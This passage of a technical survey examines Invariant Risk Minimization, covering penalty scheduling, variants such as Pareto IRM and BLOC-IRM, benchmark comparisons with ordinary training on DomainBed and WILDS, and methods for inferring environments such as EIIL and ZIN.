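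In a 2024 ICLR paper, Qiao and Low studied label noise in more detail. They found that methods such as IRM are implicitly robust to it, which improved generalization in synthetic experiments. This matters for overparameterized networks, which can memorize the wrong labels. On real datasets, however, this robustness did not necessarily make the methods more accurate than ERM. Qiao and Low suggested that spurious correlations may harm ERM less in practice than in the synthetic tasks.

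### When to raise the penalty weight

The usual compromise is to begin with little or no penalty and raise λ sharply at a chosen point. Krueger and colleagues found that the timing was critical on Colored MNIST, and that raising λ after about 100 epochs (passes through the training data) worked best. In their explanation, the network first learns features that predict the label, and the penalty then selects or adjusts them for stability. If the penalty comes too early, the network has not yet learned those features, and if it comes after the network has memorized the training data, the penalty's gradients no longer carry much information.

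They also proposed a way to choose when to raise the penalty weight without using test data. Some examples from the training environments are held back, and the weight is raised when accuracy on them starts to fall behind accuracy on the rest. In Colored MNIST, color matches the label in 85% of the pooled training data, so a training accuracy above 85% must come from memorization. Test accuracy was best when the weight was raised around the time the gap between training and held-out accuracy began to grow.

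The network already relied on color after a few epochs, with about 85% accuracy in training and 15% at test. But its accuracy on grayscale images continued to improve, so it was still learning about the digits. Stopping ERM as soon as training accuracy leveled off would have ended this learning early.

The evidence for the rule is limited because Krueger and colleagues drew it from the same Colored MNIST runs they used to illustrate it. They called for a test on another task. The penalty's timing and strength also differ greatly between tasks. For their robot-control experiments, they chose a penalty weight of 1 and raised it after 10,000 iterations.

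Zhang and colleagues varied the length of ERM training from 0 to 250 epochs and found no length that suited every method. Too much ERM training could lower the final test accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. They chose the penalty weight and the stopping point using test accuracy, so a user without test data would probably get worse results.

### The features available to the penalty

If the penalty mainly selects among existing features, it may help to give the network a wider range of features first. Zhang and colleagues developed a procedure for this, which they call Bonsai:

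1. Train a first model with ERM, and divide the training examples into those it classifies correctly and those it gets wrong.
2. Train a new model to minimize the larger of the two groups' losses, so that it can't succeed by repeating the first model's mistakes.
3. If more rounds are needed, divide the examples again using the new model and add these groups to the earlier ones.
4. Train a single network, with a separate linear output for each model, to reproduce the predictions of all of them.

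On Colored MNIST, the first model probably relies on color, so it mostly misclassifies images whose color doesn't match the label. The second model must do well on both those images and the others, which favors relying on the digit's shape. The final network represents both features, and IRMv1 can then select between them.

The next table gives test accuracies for networks trained from different starting points. In the last column, training changed only the layers on top of the Bonsai features.

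| Method | Random start | ERM first | Bonsai | Bonsai, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 54.0% | 68.9% | 66.5% | 69.9% |
| V-REx | 53.1% | 69.3% | 70.3% | 69.9% |
| CLOvE | 43.9% | 63.7% | 67.1% | 68.4% |
| ERM | 27.3% | 27.3% | 43.4% | 35.6% |

IRMv1 gains only one point of accuracy over ERM training of a well-chosen length, and only when the features are frozen. When IRMv1 could change the features, its accuracy fell below that of the ERM-trained network it started from.

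Another experiment suggests why freezing helps. Zhang and colleagues trained networks on images without color to reach the correct solution, then continued training with the largest penalty weight they considered. Test accuracy drifted down for all six methods as the networks began using color. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the penalties may be too weak or may allow unwanted solutions. In the two-bit model, a λ of 100,000 leaves a color weight of about 0.001, so a limited λ probably doesn't explain all of the drift. A network can also lower its training loss by memorizing examples, which a model with two inputs cannot do.

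The clearest gains were on Camelyon17, a tumor-detection dataset of tissue images from five hospitals. With hyperparameters chosen on data from the training hospitals, IRMv1 initialized with ERM had a test accuracy of 68.6% and a standard deviation of 6.8 points over five runs. Frozen Bonsai features raised the accuracy to 78.0% and reduced the standard deviation to 2.1 points. But ERM reached 78.2% on the same frozen features, so the whole improvement came from the features, and the penalty added nothing measurable. Adding features from a third round of discovery lowered IRMv1's accuracy to 72.7%.

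*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes IRM in large networks as "one bias among many", which fits these results. The starting weights, the architecture and the length of training also influence which features a network uses.

### Batch size and network width

Most later work on Colored MNIST copied the full batches that Arjovsky and colleagues used. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* compared full batches with batches of 1,024 images for seven IRM methods. It tested them in 19 environments, where color disagreed with the label between 5% and 95% of the time. The smaller batches raised the average accuracy of the seven methods from 67.0% to 68.4%. For IRMv1, they also reduced the difference in accuracy between the best and worst environments from 3.4 to 2.0 points.

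The proposed explanation is that full batches remove the randomness that helps gradient descent escape poor local minima. Techniques designed for large batches helped less. The best of them, which looks for solutions where small parameter changes don't raise the loss much, averaged 67.6% accuracy. Small batches also make the penalty harder to estimate, as the earlier calculations show, so below some size this noise must do more harm than good.

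Batch size also affected comparisons between methods. With full batches, IRMv0, a version that trains the final predictor w and penalizes the gradient with respect to all of its parameters, had an accuracy of 65.4%, compared with 67.1% for IRMv1. With small batches, both had an accuracy of about 68.4%, so the apparent weakness of IRMv0 came largely from the training setup. These gains of one to three points are still small compared with the effect of pretraining.

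*What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* found that nearly all the methods lost accuracy on Colored MNIST when the hidden layers were wider than the standard 390 units. This is consistent with the memorization problem, since a wider network can fit individual examples more easily.

### Conflict between risk and penalty

Even when the penalty is applied at the right time, its gradient can conflict with that of the risk term. In Colored MNIST, for example, using color lowers the risk but raises the penalty. Chen and colleagues found such conflicts for several methods and at many penalty weights in their work on Pareto IRM.

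"Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization" describes the trade-off between the risk and the penalty in terms of Pareto optimality. A model is Pareto optimal if no other model has a lower value of one without a higher value of the other. Minimizing the risk plus λ times the penalty finds only some of these models, and may miss the one we want.

The two-bit model illustrates this. ERM has a total risk of 0.436 and a total penalty of 0.0036. The invariant predictor has a risk of 0.750, and the constant zero has a risk of 1 and no penalty. Suppose sampling error gives the invariant predictor a penalty of 0.002 and the other two penalties stay the same. It then beats ERM only if λ exceeds 196, and the constant only if λ is below 125. Among these three predictors, no value of λ selects the invariant one, although it is Pareto optimal.

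The Pareto IRM algorithm therefore changes the weights during training. It first trains with ERM alone. Then, at each step, it measures the risk, the IRMv1 penalty and the V-REx penalty, and chooses weights that bring all three closer to a balance set by the user. The default balance strongly favors the penalties, with relative preferences of 1 for the risk, 10¹⁰ for the IRMv1 penalty and 10¹² for the V-REx penalty.

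The table shows test accuracies for the original Colored MNIST and for a version in which the digit is the more reliable cue.

| Method | Original | More reliable digits |
|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 67.3% | 76.8% |
| V-REx | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| Both penalties, fixed weights | 65.8% | 81.6% |
| Both penalties, Pareto IRM | 69.2% | 83.7% |

Combining the penalties with fixed weights was worse than using V-REx alone, so the adaptive weights help. But the adaptive combination improves on V-REx by less than one point in both columns. Most of the gain over IRMv1 on the second task comes from adding V-REx, which rules out the unwanted predictor that passes the linear test.

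Calculating the weights from the gradients of the whole network would take a lot of computation for large models. Chen and colleagues found that the gradients of the final layer were enough, and the figures in the table come from this final-layer version. Pareto IRM removes the need to tune λ, but the user still has to decide how long the ERM phase lasts.

### Variants that change the final predictor

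IRM Games, another variant, avoids IRMv1's gradient penalty by averaging separate predictors, but *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* points out that this average need not be optimal in any environment. With full batches on Colored MNIST, IRM Games' accuracy differed by 8.8 points between its best and worst test environments, compared with 3.4 for IRMv1. Small batches reduced the difference for IRM Games to 1.7 points.

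The same paper proposes BLOC-IRM to correct this. At each step, the algorithm updates a predictor for each environment and averages them into a shared predictor. It then changes the features to lower the shared predictor's risk and a gradient penalty in every environment. The penalty pushes the shared predictor towards being optimal in every environment, which IRM Games does not require.

Bayesian IRM and Sparse IRM, both from 2022, address the loss of accuracy in large networks. Bayesian IRM calculates its penalty from a probability distribution over final predictors instead of a single one, which makes the penalty less sensitive to overfitting. Throughout training, Sparse IRM limits how much of the network can be active, to leave less room for spurious features. These two methods and BLOC-IRM performed best when the layers of the Colored MNIST network had 800 or more units.

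*What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* also compared the variants on two other artificial tasks, using small batches for both. One adds misleading colors to pictures of objects, and the other pairs photographs with misleading MNIST digits. The table gives average accuracies across test environments.

| Method | Colored MNIST, full batch | Colored MNIST, small batch | Colored objects | Photographs with digits |
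|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 67.1% | 68.3% | 64.4% | 61.5% |
| IRM Games | 65.7% | 67.7% | 62.9% | 60.4% |
| Bayesian IRM | 67.9% | 68.7% | 65.1% | 63.0% |
| Sparse IRM | 67.7% | 68.8% | 65.0% | 62.2% |
| BLOC-IRM | – | – | 66.0% | 63.7% |

The best variant gains about two points over IRMv1. ERM averages about 40% accuracy on the last two tasks, so the original penalty already provides most of the improvement there.

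### Variants that change the penalty

Lai and Wang show that the IRMv1 penalty uses squared gradients to measure how much the risk varies as the final predictor changes. Their total-variation version uses the gradients' absolute values instead, which allows less smooth risks and feature extractors and gives very large gradients less influence on the penalty. They reported results competitive with other methods on several benchmarks, but the change doesn't by itself create a useful gradient once the network has memorized the training data and the risk is flat.

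MRI, the reversed condition from *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, compares average outputs for a given label. In the linear problems the paper analyzes, the simplified version of this condition leaves a single optimum, so gradient descent can't get trapped near the constant zero.

The paper also replaces the usual squared penalty with an augmented Lagrangian. Let c_e be the amount by which the model violates the constraint in environment e. The new objective is

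average risk + μ·Σ c_e² + Σ ν_e·c_e,

where μ is a fixed weight and ν_e is a multiplier that starts at zero. At each step, the algorithm adds to ν_e in proportion to c_e, so a violation that persists gradually becomes more costly. The pressure from a squared penalty fades as c_e approaches zero, which is why IRMv1 leaves a small weight on color at any finite λ. The multiplier keeps up the pressure, so a moderate μ of about 10 is enough.

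This change in training helped IRMv1 more than it helped MRI. The test accuracies were as follows:

| Method | Original Colored MNIST | More reliable digits | Shapes and textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1, squared penalty | 23% | 52% | 52% |
| IRMv1, augmented Lagrangian | 66% | 91% | 77% |
| MRI, squared penalty | 63% | 86% | 85% |
| MRI, augmented Lagrangian | 65% | 90% | 86% |

The last task is to classify images of overlapping waves, where the low-frequency wave is the stable feature and the high-frequency wave is spurious. MRI has a clear advantage on this task. On the two Colored MNIST tasks, IRMv1 matches MRI once training no longer drives the outputs to zero, but still has a higher test loss. Other groups have obtained about 67% from IRMv1 on the original task with a squared penalty and careful scheduling, so the 23% is a severe failure rather than the method's usual performance.

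Later variants address specific weaknesses or applications. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) adds synthetic shifts to the training environments when calculating the penalty, aiming to keep it informative when there are few environments or the network is overparameterized.

*Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift* (2026) fits the best linear predictor in each environment and penalizes the squared distances between these predictors. It also uses an adversarial classifier trained to identify the environment from the features. The distance penalty resembles the one that Arjovsky and colleagues rejected and has the same weakness. In Example 1, with the features X1 and cX2, the penalty equals 0.0019·(1 + 1/c²), so gradient descent on it would again make the spurious feature larger. Normalizing the features would not fix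 this, because a network could still mix a little of X2 into a second feature.

*Automatic, Debiased, and Invariant Counterfactual Generation under General Interventions* (2026) uses an invariance penalty in a model that generates counterfactual outcomes, such as how a patient would have responded to a different treatment. The paper proves that the model approaches the best invariant generator in its class, with an error that comes partly from enforcing stability across environments. The proof applies to the model that minimizes the objective and does not show whether gradient descent on a deep network finds that model.

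## Results on benchmarks against ordinary training

Practitioners training a network with IRMv1 must choose the penalty weight λ, when to increase it, and when to stop training without data from the environment where the model will be used. Such choices usually rely on accuracy on held-out examples. Here those examples come from the training environments, where a spurious feature still helps predict the label, so choosing by accuracy can favor a model that relies on that feature.

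*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) treats the choice of settings as part of the learning problem. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four inventors of IRM, recommend that anyone who proposes a training method for new environments also specify how to choose its settings and disclose any use of test data. Some earlier papers didn't say how they chose their settings, so differences in tuning may explain some of the gains they reported. To compare methods under equal conditions, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a collection of datasets and training code.

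### DomainBed

The first release contains seven image datasets:

- Colored MNIST, with three environments in which the color disagrees with the label 10%, 20% and 90% of the time
- Rotated MNIST, with digits at six angles
- VLCS, with photographs from four older collections
- PACS, with photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of seven classes
- Office-Home, with 65 classes of object in four styles
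- Terra Incognita, with wild animals at four of the camera sites that Beery and colleagues studied
- DomainNet, with 586,575 images of 345 classes in six styles

For each dataset, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hid each environment in turn and trained on the others. They tried each method with 20 random combinations of settings. For IRM, these included a λ between 0.1 and 100,000 and a penalty schedule of 1 to 10,000 steps. On the five datasets of larger images, every method started from the same ResNet-50, pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection. They ran the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

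They then picked among the 20 combinations in three ways:

1. **Training environments:** hold back 20% of each training environment and choose the model with the highest accuracy on the pooled held-back images.
2. **Leave one out:** for each combination, leave out each training environment in turn and measure accuracy on it. Choose the combination with the best average and retrain it on all the training environments.
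3. **Test environment:** choose the model with the highest accuracy on held-back images from the test environment, using only the end of each run. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an oracle and don't consider it a valid way to benchmark.

The table gives the average test accuracy of ERM and IRM under each rule, in percent.

| Dataset | Training: ERM | Training: IRM | Leave one out: ERM | Leave one out: IRM | Test: ERM | Test: IRM |
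|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0 | 51.8 | 34.2 | 36.3 | 58.5 | 70.2 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 97.9 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 98.1 | 97.9 |
| VLCS | 77.4 | 78.1 | 76.8 | 77.2 | 77.8 | 77.1 |
| PACS | 85.7 | 84.4 | 83.3 | 82.9 | 87.1 | 84.6 |
| Office-Home | 67.5 | 66.6 | 67.3 | 66.7 | 67.1 | 67.2 |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2 | 47.9 | 46.2 | 44.0 | 52.7 | 50.9 |
| DomainNet | 41.2 | 35.7 | 40.8 | 35.3 | 41.6 | 36.0 |
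| Average | 67.0 | 66.0 | 63.8 | 62.9 | 68.9 | 69.2 |

With selection on the training environments, IRM and ERM are within 1.3 points of each other on every dataset except DomainNet. Of these datasets, IRM is slightly ahead on VLCS and Terra Incognita and slightly behind on the others. On DomainNet it is 5.5 points behind, which accounts for most of the difference between the averages. With selection on the test environment, IRM has the higher average only because of Colored MNIST. Without that dataset, ERM averages 70.7% and IRM about 69%.

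None of the other eight methods beat ERM's average by more than one point under any rule either. ERM also beat the best published results on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made that comparison. They attribute this to a larger network, more varied training images and careful tuning, which suggests that some earlier methods had looked good because the comparisons used a weak version of ERM.

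Dong, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization*, compared 22 methods on the same datasets, choosing settings by performance on the test environment. IRM beat ERM on Colored MNIST (67.7% compared with 57.8%) but did worse on the other six datasets, and it had the worst average rank of all the methods. Fishr, which matches the variance of gradients across environments, reached 68.8% on Colored MNIST and did at least as well as ERM on DomainNet, so a method can improve on the artificial task without doing worse on natural images.

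### Why the Colored MNIST result disappears

The near-tie on Colored MNIST is an average over three very different test environments:

| How often color is wrong in the test environment | Training: ERM | Training: IRM | Leave one out: ERM | Leave one out: IRM | Test: ERM | Test: IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72.7 | 72.0 | 46.0 | 49.3 | 72.3 | 72.7 |
| 20% | 73.2 | 73.2 | 46.6 | 49.5 | 73.1 | 72.8 |
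| 90% | 10.0 | 10.1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 30.0 | 65.2 |

Only the bottom row corresponds to the original task. In the other two, the training data already include the environment where color misleads. When the 90% environment is hidden, for example, color is right 80% of the time in one training environment and 10% in the other, or 45% overall, so even ERM has to use the digits' shapes.

In the bottom row, a network that follows color is right on about 85% of the held-back training images, while one that reads the digits perfectly is right on 75%. Choosing the highest accuracy therefore picks a network that follows color whenever the 20 candidates include one. At least one of IRM's runs learned to rely mostly on the digits, as the 65.2% shows, but selection on the training environments discarded it. Judging each candidate by its worst training environment wouldn't help, because a network that follows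 color is right 80% of the time even there.

Leaving one environment out fails for a different reason. With only two training environments, the network trains on just one, which contains no evidence that color is unreliable. The near-50% scores in the upper rows probably have a related cause. In those rows, a network that learns color in one training environment is right only 10% or 20% of the time in the other, while a network that has learned almost nothing is right half the time, so the rule favors settings that learn very little.

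A model selection rule for this task has to reward stability across environments as well as accuracy. Selecting for equal accuracy across the training environments would favor a network that relies on the digit, but a network that guesses at random also has equal accuracy. The IRMv1 objective can't be used to choose λ, since its value depends on λ. Held-out calibration error, which Wald and colleagues used, is a more promising criterion.

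Selecting models on test data reproduces the original result. Dong and colleagues did this on the original task and obtained 65.6% accuracy for IRM and 14.0% for ERM. But a high score obtained this way doesn't prove that the model is invariant. Naganuma, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) trained more than 20,000 models for *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, and one trained with plain ERM reached 89.3% on DomainBed's Colored MNIST. Digit shape alone allows at most 75% accuracy, so color must have contributed to that score.

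### Shifts that arise in real data

Cartoons and sketches are unlike the new environments, such as hospitals, that IRM is meant to handle. *WILDS* (2020) collects datasets with environments closer to those a user would meet, and reports results for IRM on nine of them. It uses separate labeled data to choose λ and the stopping point, with a shift similar to, but distinct from, the one in the test set. For the wildlife pictures, the training, selection and test images came from separate sets of cameras. This is fairer than choosing on the test environment, but it requires labeled data from extra environments.

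| Dataset | What changes | Score | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Camera site | Macro F1 (all species count equally) | 31.0 | 15.1 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | Accuracy | 70.3 | 64.2 |
| RxRx1 | Laboratory batch | Accuracy | 29.9 | 8.2 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Molecular structure | Average precision | 27.2 | 15.6 |
| CivilComments | Group mentioned in a comment | Accuracy on the worst group | 56.0 | 66.3 |
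| FMoW | Year and region | Accuracy in the worst region | 32.3 | 30.0 |
| PovertyMap | Country | Lower of urban and rural correlations | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Amazon | Reviewer | Accuracy at the 10th percentile of reviewers | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| Py150 | Code repository | Accuracy on class and method names | 67.9 | 64.3 |

IRM did worse than ERM on eight of the nine datasets. On Camelyon17 and PovertyMap the difference is smaller than the variation between runs, but on iWildCam, RxRx1 and the molecule dataset IRM scored 40% to 75% lower than ERM. IRM with λ = 0 is ERM, so a wide enough search over λ should at worst have produced a tie. Gaps this large suggest that the tested penalty weights were harmful. Having many environments doesn't explain the pattern, since the Amazon training data come from more than 5,000 reviewers and IRM scored only 1.4 points lower there.

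IRM's one success was on CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic comments. The environments depend on which demographic groups a comment mentions, and the score is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. IRM raised this score by about 10 points, but *WILDS* attributes the gain to sampling, because its implementation of IRM showed the network more examples from the minority group. CORAL, which matches feature distributions, benefited from the same sampling and scored almost the same (65.6%). Minimizing the worst group's loss did better than either, at 70.0%. A fair test of the penalty would give ERM the same sampling. Naganuma and colleagues found that changing only the optimizer moved ERM's best score on this dataset between 45% and 60%, a wider range than IRM's gain.

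Invariance has improved results only on data to which researchers added a spurious correlation, such as Colored MNIST and similar tasks with colored objects and paired digits. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* found the same limit for methods of this kind in general, using clinical data with artificial shifts.

In that 2021 paper, the methods significantly outperformed ERM only when the added correlation was so strong that ERM relied on it completely and did worse than chance once the correlation reversed. Even then, the methods performed much worse than ERM trained on the data without the added correlation.

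### Explaining the ties

A tie with ERM could mean there was no harmful spurious correlation to remove. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that, outside Colored MNIST, the environments in DomainBed change the pictures but probably not how a picture maps to its label. Naganuma and colleagues classify all of these datasets as cases of covariate shift, which would explain the ties if the models are flexible enough. However, the relation between a picture's background and its label could still change.

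Comparing many models gives more direct evidence. If a shortcut helps in training and hurts at test, models with higher accuracy in the training environments should do worse in the new one. Naganuma and colleagues report this negative relation on Colored MNIST, but on most of the other datasets the two accuracies rise together. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited the leading benchmarks and found the same positive relation in most of them (*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, 2025). They conclude that these datasets don't test for reliance on spurious features, and suggest building better ones from natural interventions, such as a pandemic. *Spawrious* (2023) makes a similar point about FMoW, whose test images come from later years but don't reverse the correlations in the training data.

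However, an average can hide such failures. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched the test sets of widely used benchmarks for groups of examples on which higher training-environment accuracy predicts lower test accuracy. Some of the groups made up more than half of the test set. A search for this pattern will tend to find it even by chance, but chance is an unlikely explanation for groups that large whose examples share recognizable content. IRM might help on such examples even if its average accuracy is no better than ERM's.

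A good test score also doesn't show that ERM avoided the shortcut. Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, gives an example much like the two-bit model. A stable cue is right 77.5% of the time in every environment, a shortcut is right 90% of the time in training, and ERM learns to follow the shortcut. The trained model beats the stable rule in a new environment where the shortcut is right 85% of the time, but does worse than guessing in one where the shortcut is right 35% of the time.

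Alternatively, the network may already have the features it needs. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) argue in *Domain-Adjusted Regression* that ERM learns good enough features and that the final predictor is the weak point. They infer that retraining only the last layer on a little data from the target environment would give excellent results. If so, IRM has little to gain from changing the features, though it could still help choose the weights on them. The Camelyon17 experiment by Zhang and colleagues only partly fits this account, because richer features helped there even without target data.

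Finally, the penalty may not work as intended. This is the most likely explanation for the losses on DomainNet and in *WILDS*, because neither a harmless shift nor good features would make IRM worse than ERM. The equal search budget also puts IRM at a disadvantage. Only about a sixth of DomainBed's random draws have a λ below 1, so only three or four of IRM's 20 draws are close to ERM, while ERM gets all 20.

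Several checks can help to tell these explanations apart:

- **Train on data from the target environment.** If accuracy stays low, the environment is simply hard. The *WILDS* team found this with records of New York police stops, where models did worst on some racial groups and locations even when trained specifically on them. On FMoW, by contrast, adding target data raised the score from 32.3% to 48.6%, so there is something for a better method to gain.
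- **Retrain only the last layer on target data.** If this closes the gap, the features were adequate and the final predictor was at fault.
- **Choose settings on the test environment.** If IRM then pulls ahead, as on Colored MNIST, the obstacle was selection. On DomainBed's natural images it doesn't, so better selection alone would probably not rescue it.
- **Measure the penalty on held-out training data.** If it is already near zero for ERM, IRM has little to correct. If it stays high for IRM, the optimization has probably failed, unless poor fit or unequal label noise is the cause. A low penalty with poor test accuracy means that the invariance didn't extend to the new environment, or that the linear test let a bad predictor through.

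On PACS, VLCS and Office-Home, IRM gains little or nothing over ordinary training, even when its settings are chosen on test data. The best explanation seems to be that these datasets lack the kind of shift IRM is designed to handle, since accuracy on the training domains and accuracy on the test domain rise together.

### Newer benchmarks and stronger pretrained models

IRM is still a standard point of comparison. *EmoPhone* (2026), a benchmark for recognizing emotional states from phone and wearable data, includes it as the "canonical" method based on invariance. Its reported scores on the older image datasets have not improved, as a comparison in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) shows. With a ResNet-50 and selection on the training environments, the accuracies were:

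| Method | PACS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 83.8% | 66.6% | 47.2% | 41.6% | 59.8% |
| IRM | 81.1% | 58.2% | 38.7% | 30.6% | 52.2% |

On the same four datasets, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had measured averages of 60.4% for ERM and 58.7% for IRM. In the later comparison, ERM's average is nearly the same, but IRM's is more than six points lower. The method hasn't changed, so the drop probably reflects different settings, which makes the larger gap weak evidence about IRM itself. Replacing the ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, raised ERM's average in the later comparison to 61.9%. That matches the best of the specialized ResNet-50 methods in the table, but ERM's accuracy on Terra Incognita fell from 47.2% to 42.0%.

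When models start from much stronger pretraining, a high average on DomainBed may reflect that pretraining more than the method applied afterwards. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) studied methods that start from CLIP, a type of model that learns to match pictures with captions from hundreds of millions of examples. Before any further training, they measured how closely CLIP matched each test picture to the name of its class. After training, accuracy was close to perfect on the pictures with the best match and could be almost zero on those with the worst. Every method did poorly on the badly matched pictures, and newer methods did no better on them than older ones.

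Specialized methods have also struggled to beat simple ones outside ordinary image classification. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) compared nine methods on six datasets that combine several types of input. Under equal conditions, the specialized methods only marginally outperformed strong baselines, and all of them performed well below a model trained on the target environment. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) found that benchmarks built around spurious correlations often disagree, so a method near the top on one can do badly on another. Someone choosing between IRM and ERM for a new problem would learn more from a benchmark whose shortcut is about as hard to avoid as the one they expect to face.

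## Missing environment labels, and use with language models

IRM requires knowing which environment each training example came from, but large datasets usually pool material from many places without recording the source of each example. Qiu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization*, object that environment labels for graph data, such as molecules, are costly to obtain and typically unavailable. To use IRM on such data, researchers have to divide the examples into environments by some recorded variable or let an algorithm infer the division.

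### Choosing a split

Many datasets record when, where or with what device someone collected each example. Such a variable makes a good split if it changes the relation between the spurious feature and the label but leaves the stable relation alone. Other splits can mislead IRM, as the two-bit model shows. Pool the two training environments of Colored MNIST, so that the digit matches the label 75% of the time and the color 85%. Then divide the pool again:

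| Split by | IRM solution | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Same as ERM | Both bits have a stable relation to the label |
| Color | Same as ERM | No input occurs in both environments |
| Label | None | The average label is +1 in one environment and −1 in the other, whatever the features |
| Whether the digit matches the label | Color only | Color matches the label 85% of the time in both |
| Whether the color matches the label | Digit only | The digit matches the label 75% of the time in both |

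IRM needs environments in which color predicts the label to different degrees. Splitting the pictures into red and green ones doesn't provide that, though it is tempting for someone who already suspects color. The split by digit match is worse than no split, because it reverses which feature looks stable and which looks spurious.

Natural divisions of text can be uninformative too. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* describes a test by Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021) on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. IRM helped little when the environments were genres of writing. It did better with environments built to differ in how common a known bias was.

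### Inferring a split from a model's errors

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, propose a method, EIIL, that needs no environment labels:

1. Train a reference model on the pooled data, usually with ERM, and freeze it.
2. Give each training example a probability of belonging to each of two environments. Adjust these probabilities to make the reference model's IRMv1 penalty as large as possible.
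3. Train a new model from scratch with an invariance method, using the inferred environments.

The second step has a simple solution for logistic loss. Each example contributes f(σ(f) − Y) to the derivative. This contribution is negative if the reference model classifies the example correctly and positive if it doesn't. Contributions with opposite signs cancel within an environment, so the penalty is largest when one environment contains all the correctly classified examples and the other contains all the misclassified ones.

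On Colored MNIST, an ERM reference model relies mostly on color, so EIIL infers environments close to the split in the last row of the table. These environments differ from each other far more than the original ones do. When the loss is half the squared error, the color-only predictor 0.7·X2 has a total penalty of about 0.01 in the original environments and 1.46 in the inferred ones.

The table compares EIIL with ERM and with a method that receives the true environment or group labels. For the last two datasets, the score is accuracy on the worst group.

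| Dataset | ERM | EIIL | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 13.8% | 68.4% | 65.5% |
| Birds on land and water backgrounds | 60.3% | 78.7% | 84.6% |
| CivilComments | 61.6% | 67.0% | 69.8% |

Creager and colleagues trained the final model with the IRM penalty only on Colored MNIST. On the other two datasets, they passed the inferred environments to the method that minimizes the worst group's loss. On CivilComments, they tuned every method by its worst-group accuracy on validation data, so EIIL still relied on some group labels.

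EIIL depends on a reference model that uses the spurious feature. If Colored MNIST had only 5% of its labels flipped, the digit would match the label 95% of the time and color 85%, so ERM would rely on the digit. Its errors would be the images with flipped labels, and EIIL would separate them from the rest, making color the stable feature. Creager and colleagues found this pattern when they varied the flipping rate. Above 20%, EIIL did at least as well as IRM with the original environments. Between 10% and 20%, it did worse than IRM but better than ERM. Below 10%, it failed while ERM did well.

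A hand-coded reference model that used only color worked at every flipping rate, but writing such a model requires already knowing the shortcut. For the bird pictures, a partly trained reference model worked better than a fully trained one. Creager and colleagues suspect this is because ERM learns easy features, such as the background, first.

*Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023) trains the inference model and the invariant model in alternation, so that each can correct the other. Creager and colleagues had tried alternating updates and seen no benefit.

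### Why inputs and labels are not enough

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, show that no method can solve this problem in general from inputs and labels alone. Their counterexample uses two ways of generating the same pooled data:

| | Digit matches label | Color matches label |
|---|---|---|
| Process A, environments 1 and 2 | 75% and 75% | 80% and 90% |
| Process B, environments 1 and 2 | 80% and 70% | 85% and 85% |
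| Either process, pooled | 75% | 85% |

The stable feature is the digit in process A and color in process B. In both, the digit and the color match the label independently of each other, so the pooled distributions are identical. An algorithm that receives only the pooled data must therefore treat the two cases alike, and it will be wrong in at least one.

Lin and colleagues confirmed this with images. EIIL had a test accuracy of 67.2% on Colored MNIST, which follows process A, but 17.8% on a version that follows process B. IRM with the true environments reached 66.4% on the first and 84.7% on the second. Their Theorem 1 extends the argument to other distributions. For data with stable and spurious features, some other process gives the same distribution with different stable features, so collecting more pooled data doesn't help.

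An unaided method can still succeed if its assumption holds. EIIL assumes that ERM relies mainly on the spurious feature. Qiu and colleagues assume that the part of a graph that determines its label varies less between environments than the rest does. Their assumption would fail in Example 1, where the variance of the cause X1 doubles from one environment to the other.

Lin and colleagues propose using additional recorded variables, Z, such as the time or place of a photograph. Their method, ZIN, learns a rule that sorts examples into environments using only Z. The rule is trained to maximize an invariance penalty, while the model is trained to minimize it. The penalty measures how much lower the loss would be if each environment had its own final predictor on top of the shared features. This makes it closer to IRM's original constraint than the IRMv1 penalty is.

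Z has to meet two conditions:

- **It preserves invariance.** Once the stable features are known, no split based on Z gives more information about the label.
- **It exposes the spurious features.** For each spurious feature, some split based on Z changes how that feature relates to the label.

Lin and colleagues prove that these conditions are sufficient when the method selects among given features, the final predictor is flexible enough and λ lies in a suitable range. They also assume that every feature carries some information of its own and that adding a feature can't cancel a spurious feature's penalty. Under similar assumptions, they prove that ZIN selects the wrong features if either condition fails. The guarantee extends to linear mixtures of features, but not to general neural networks.

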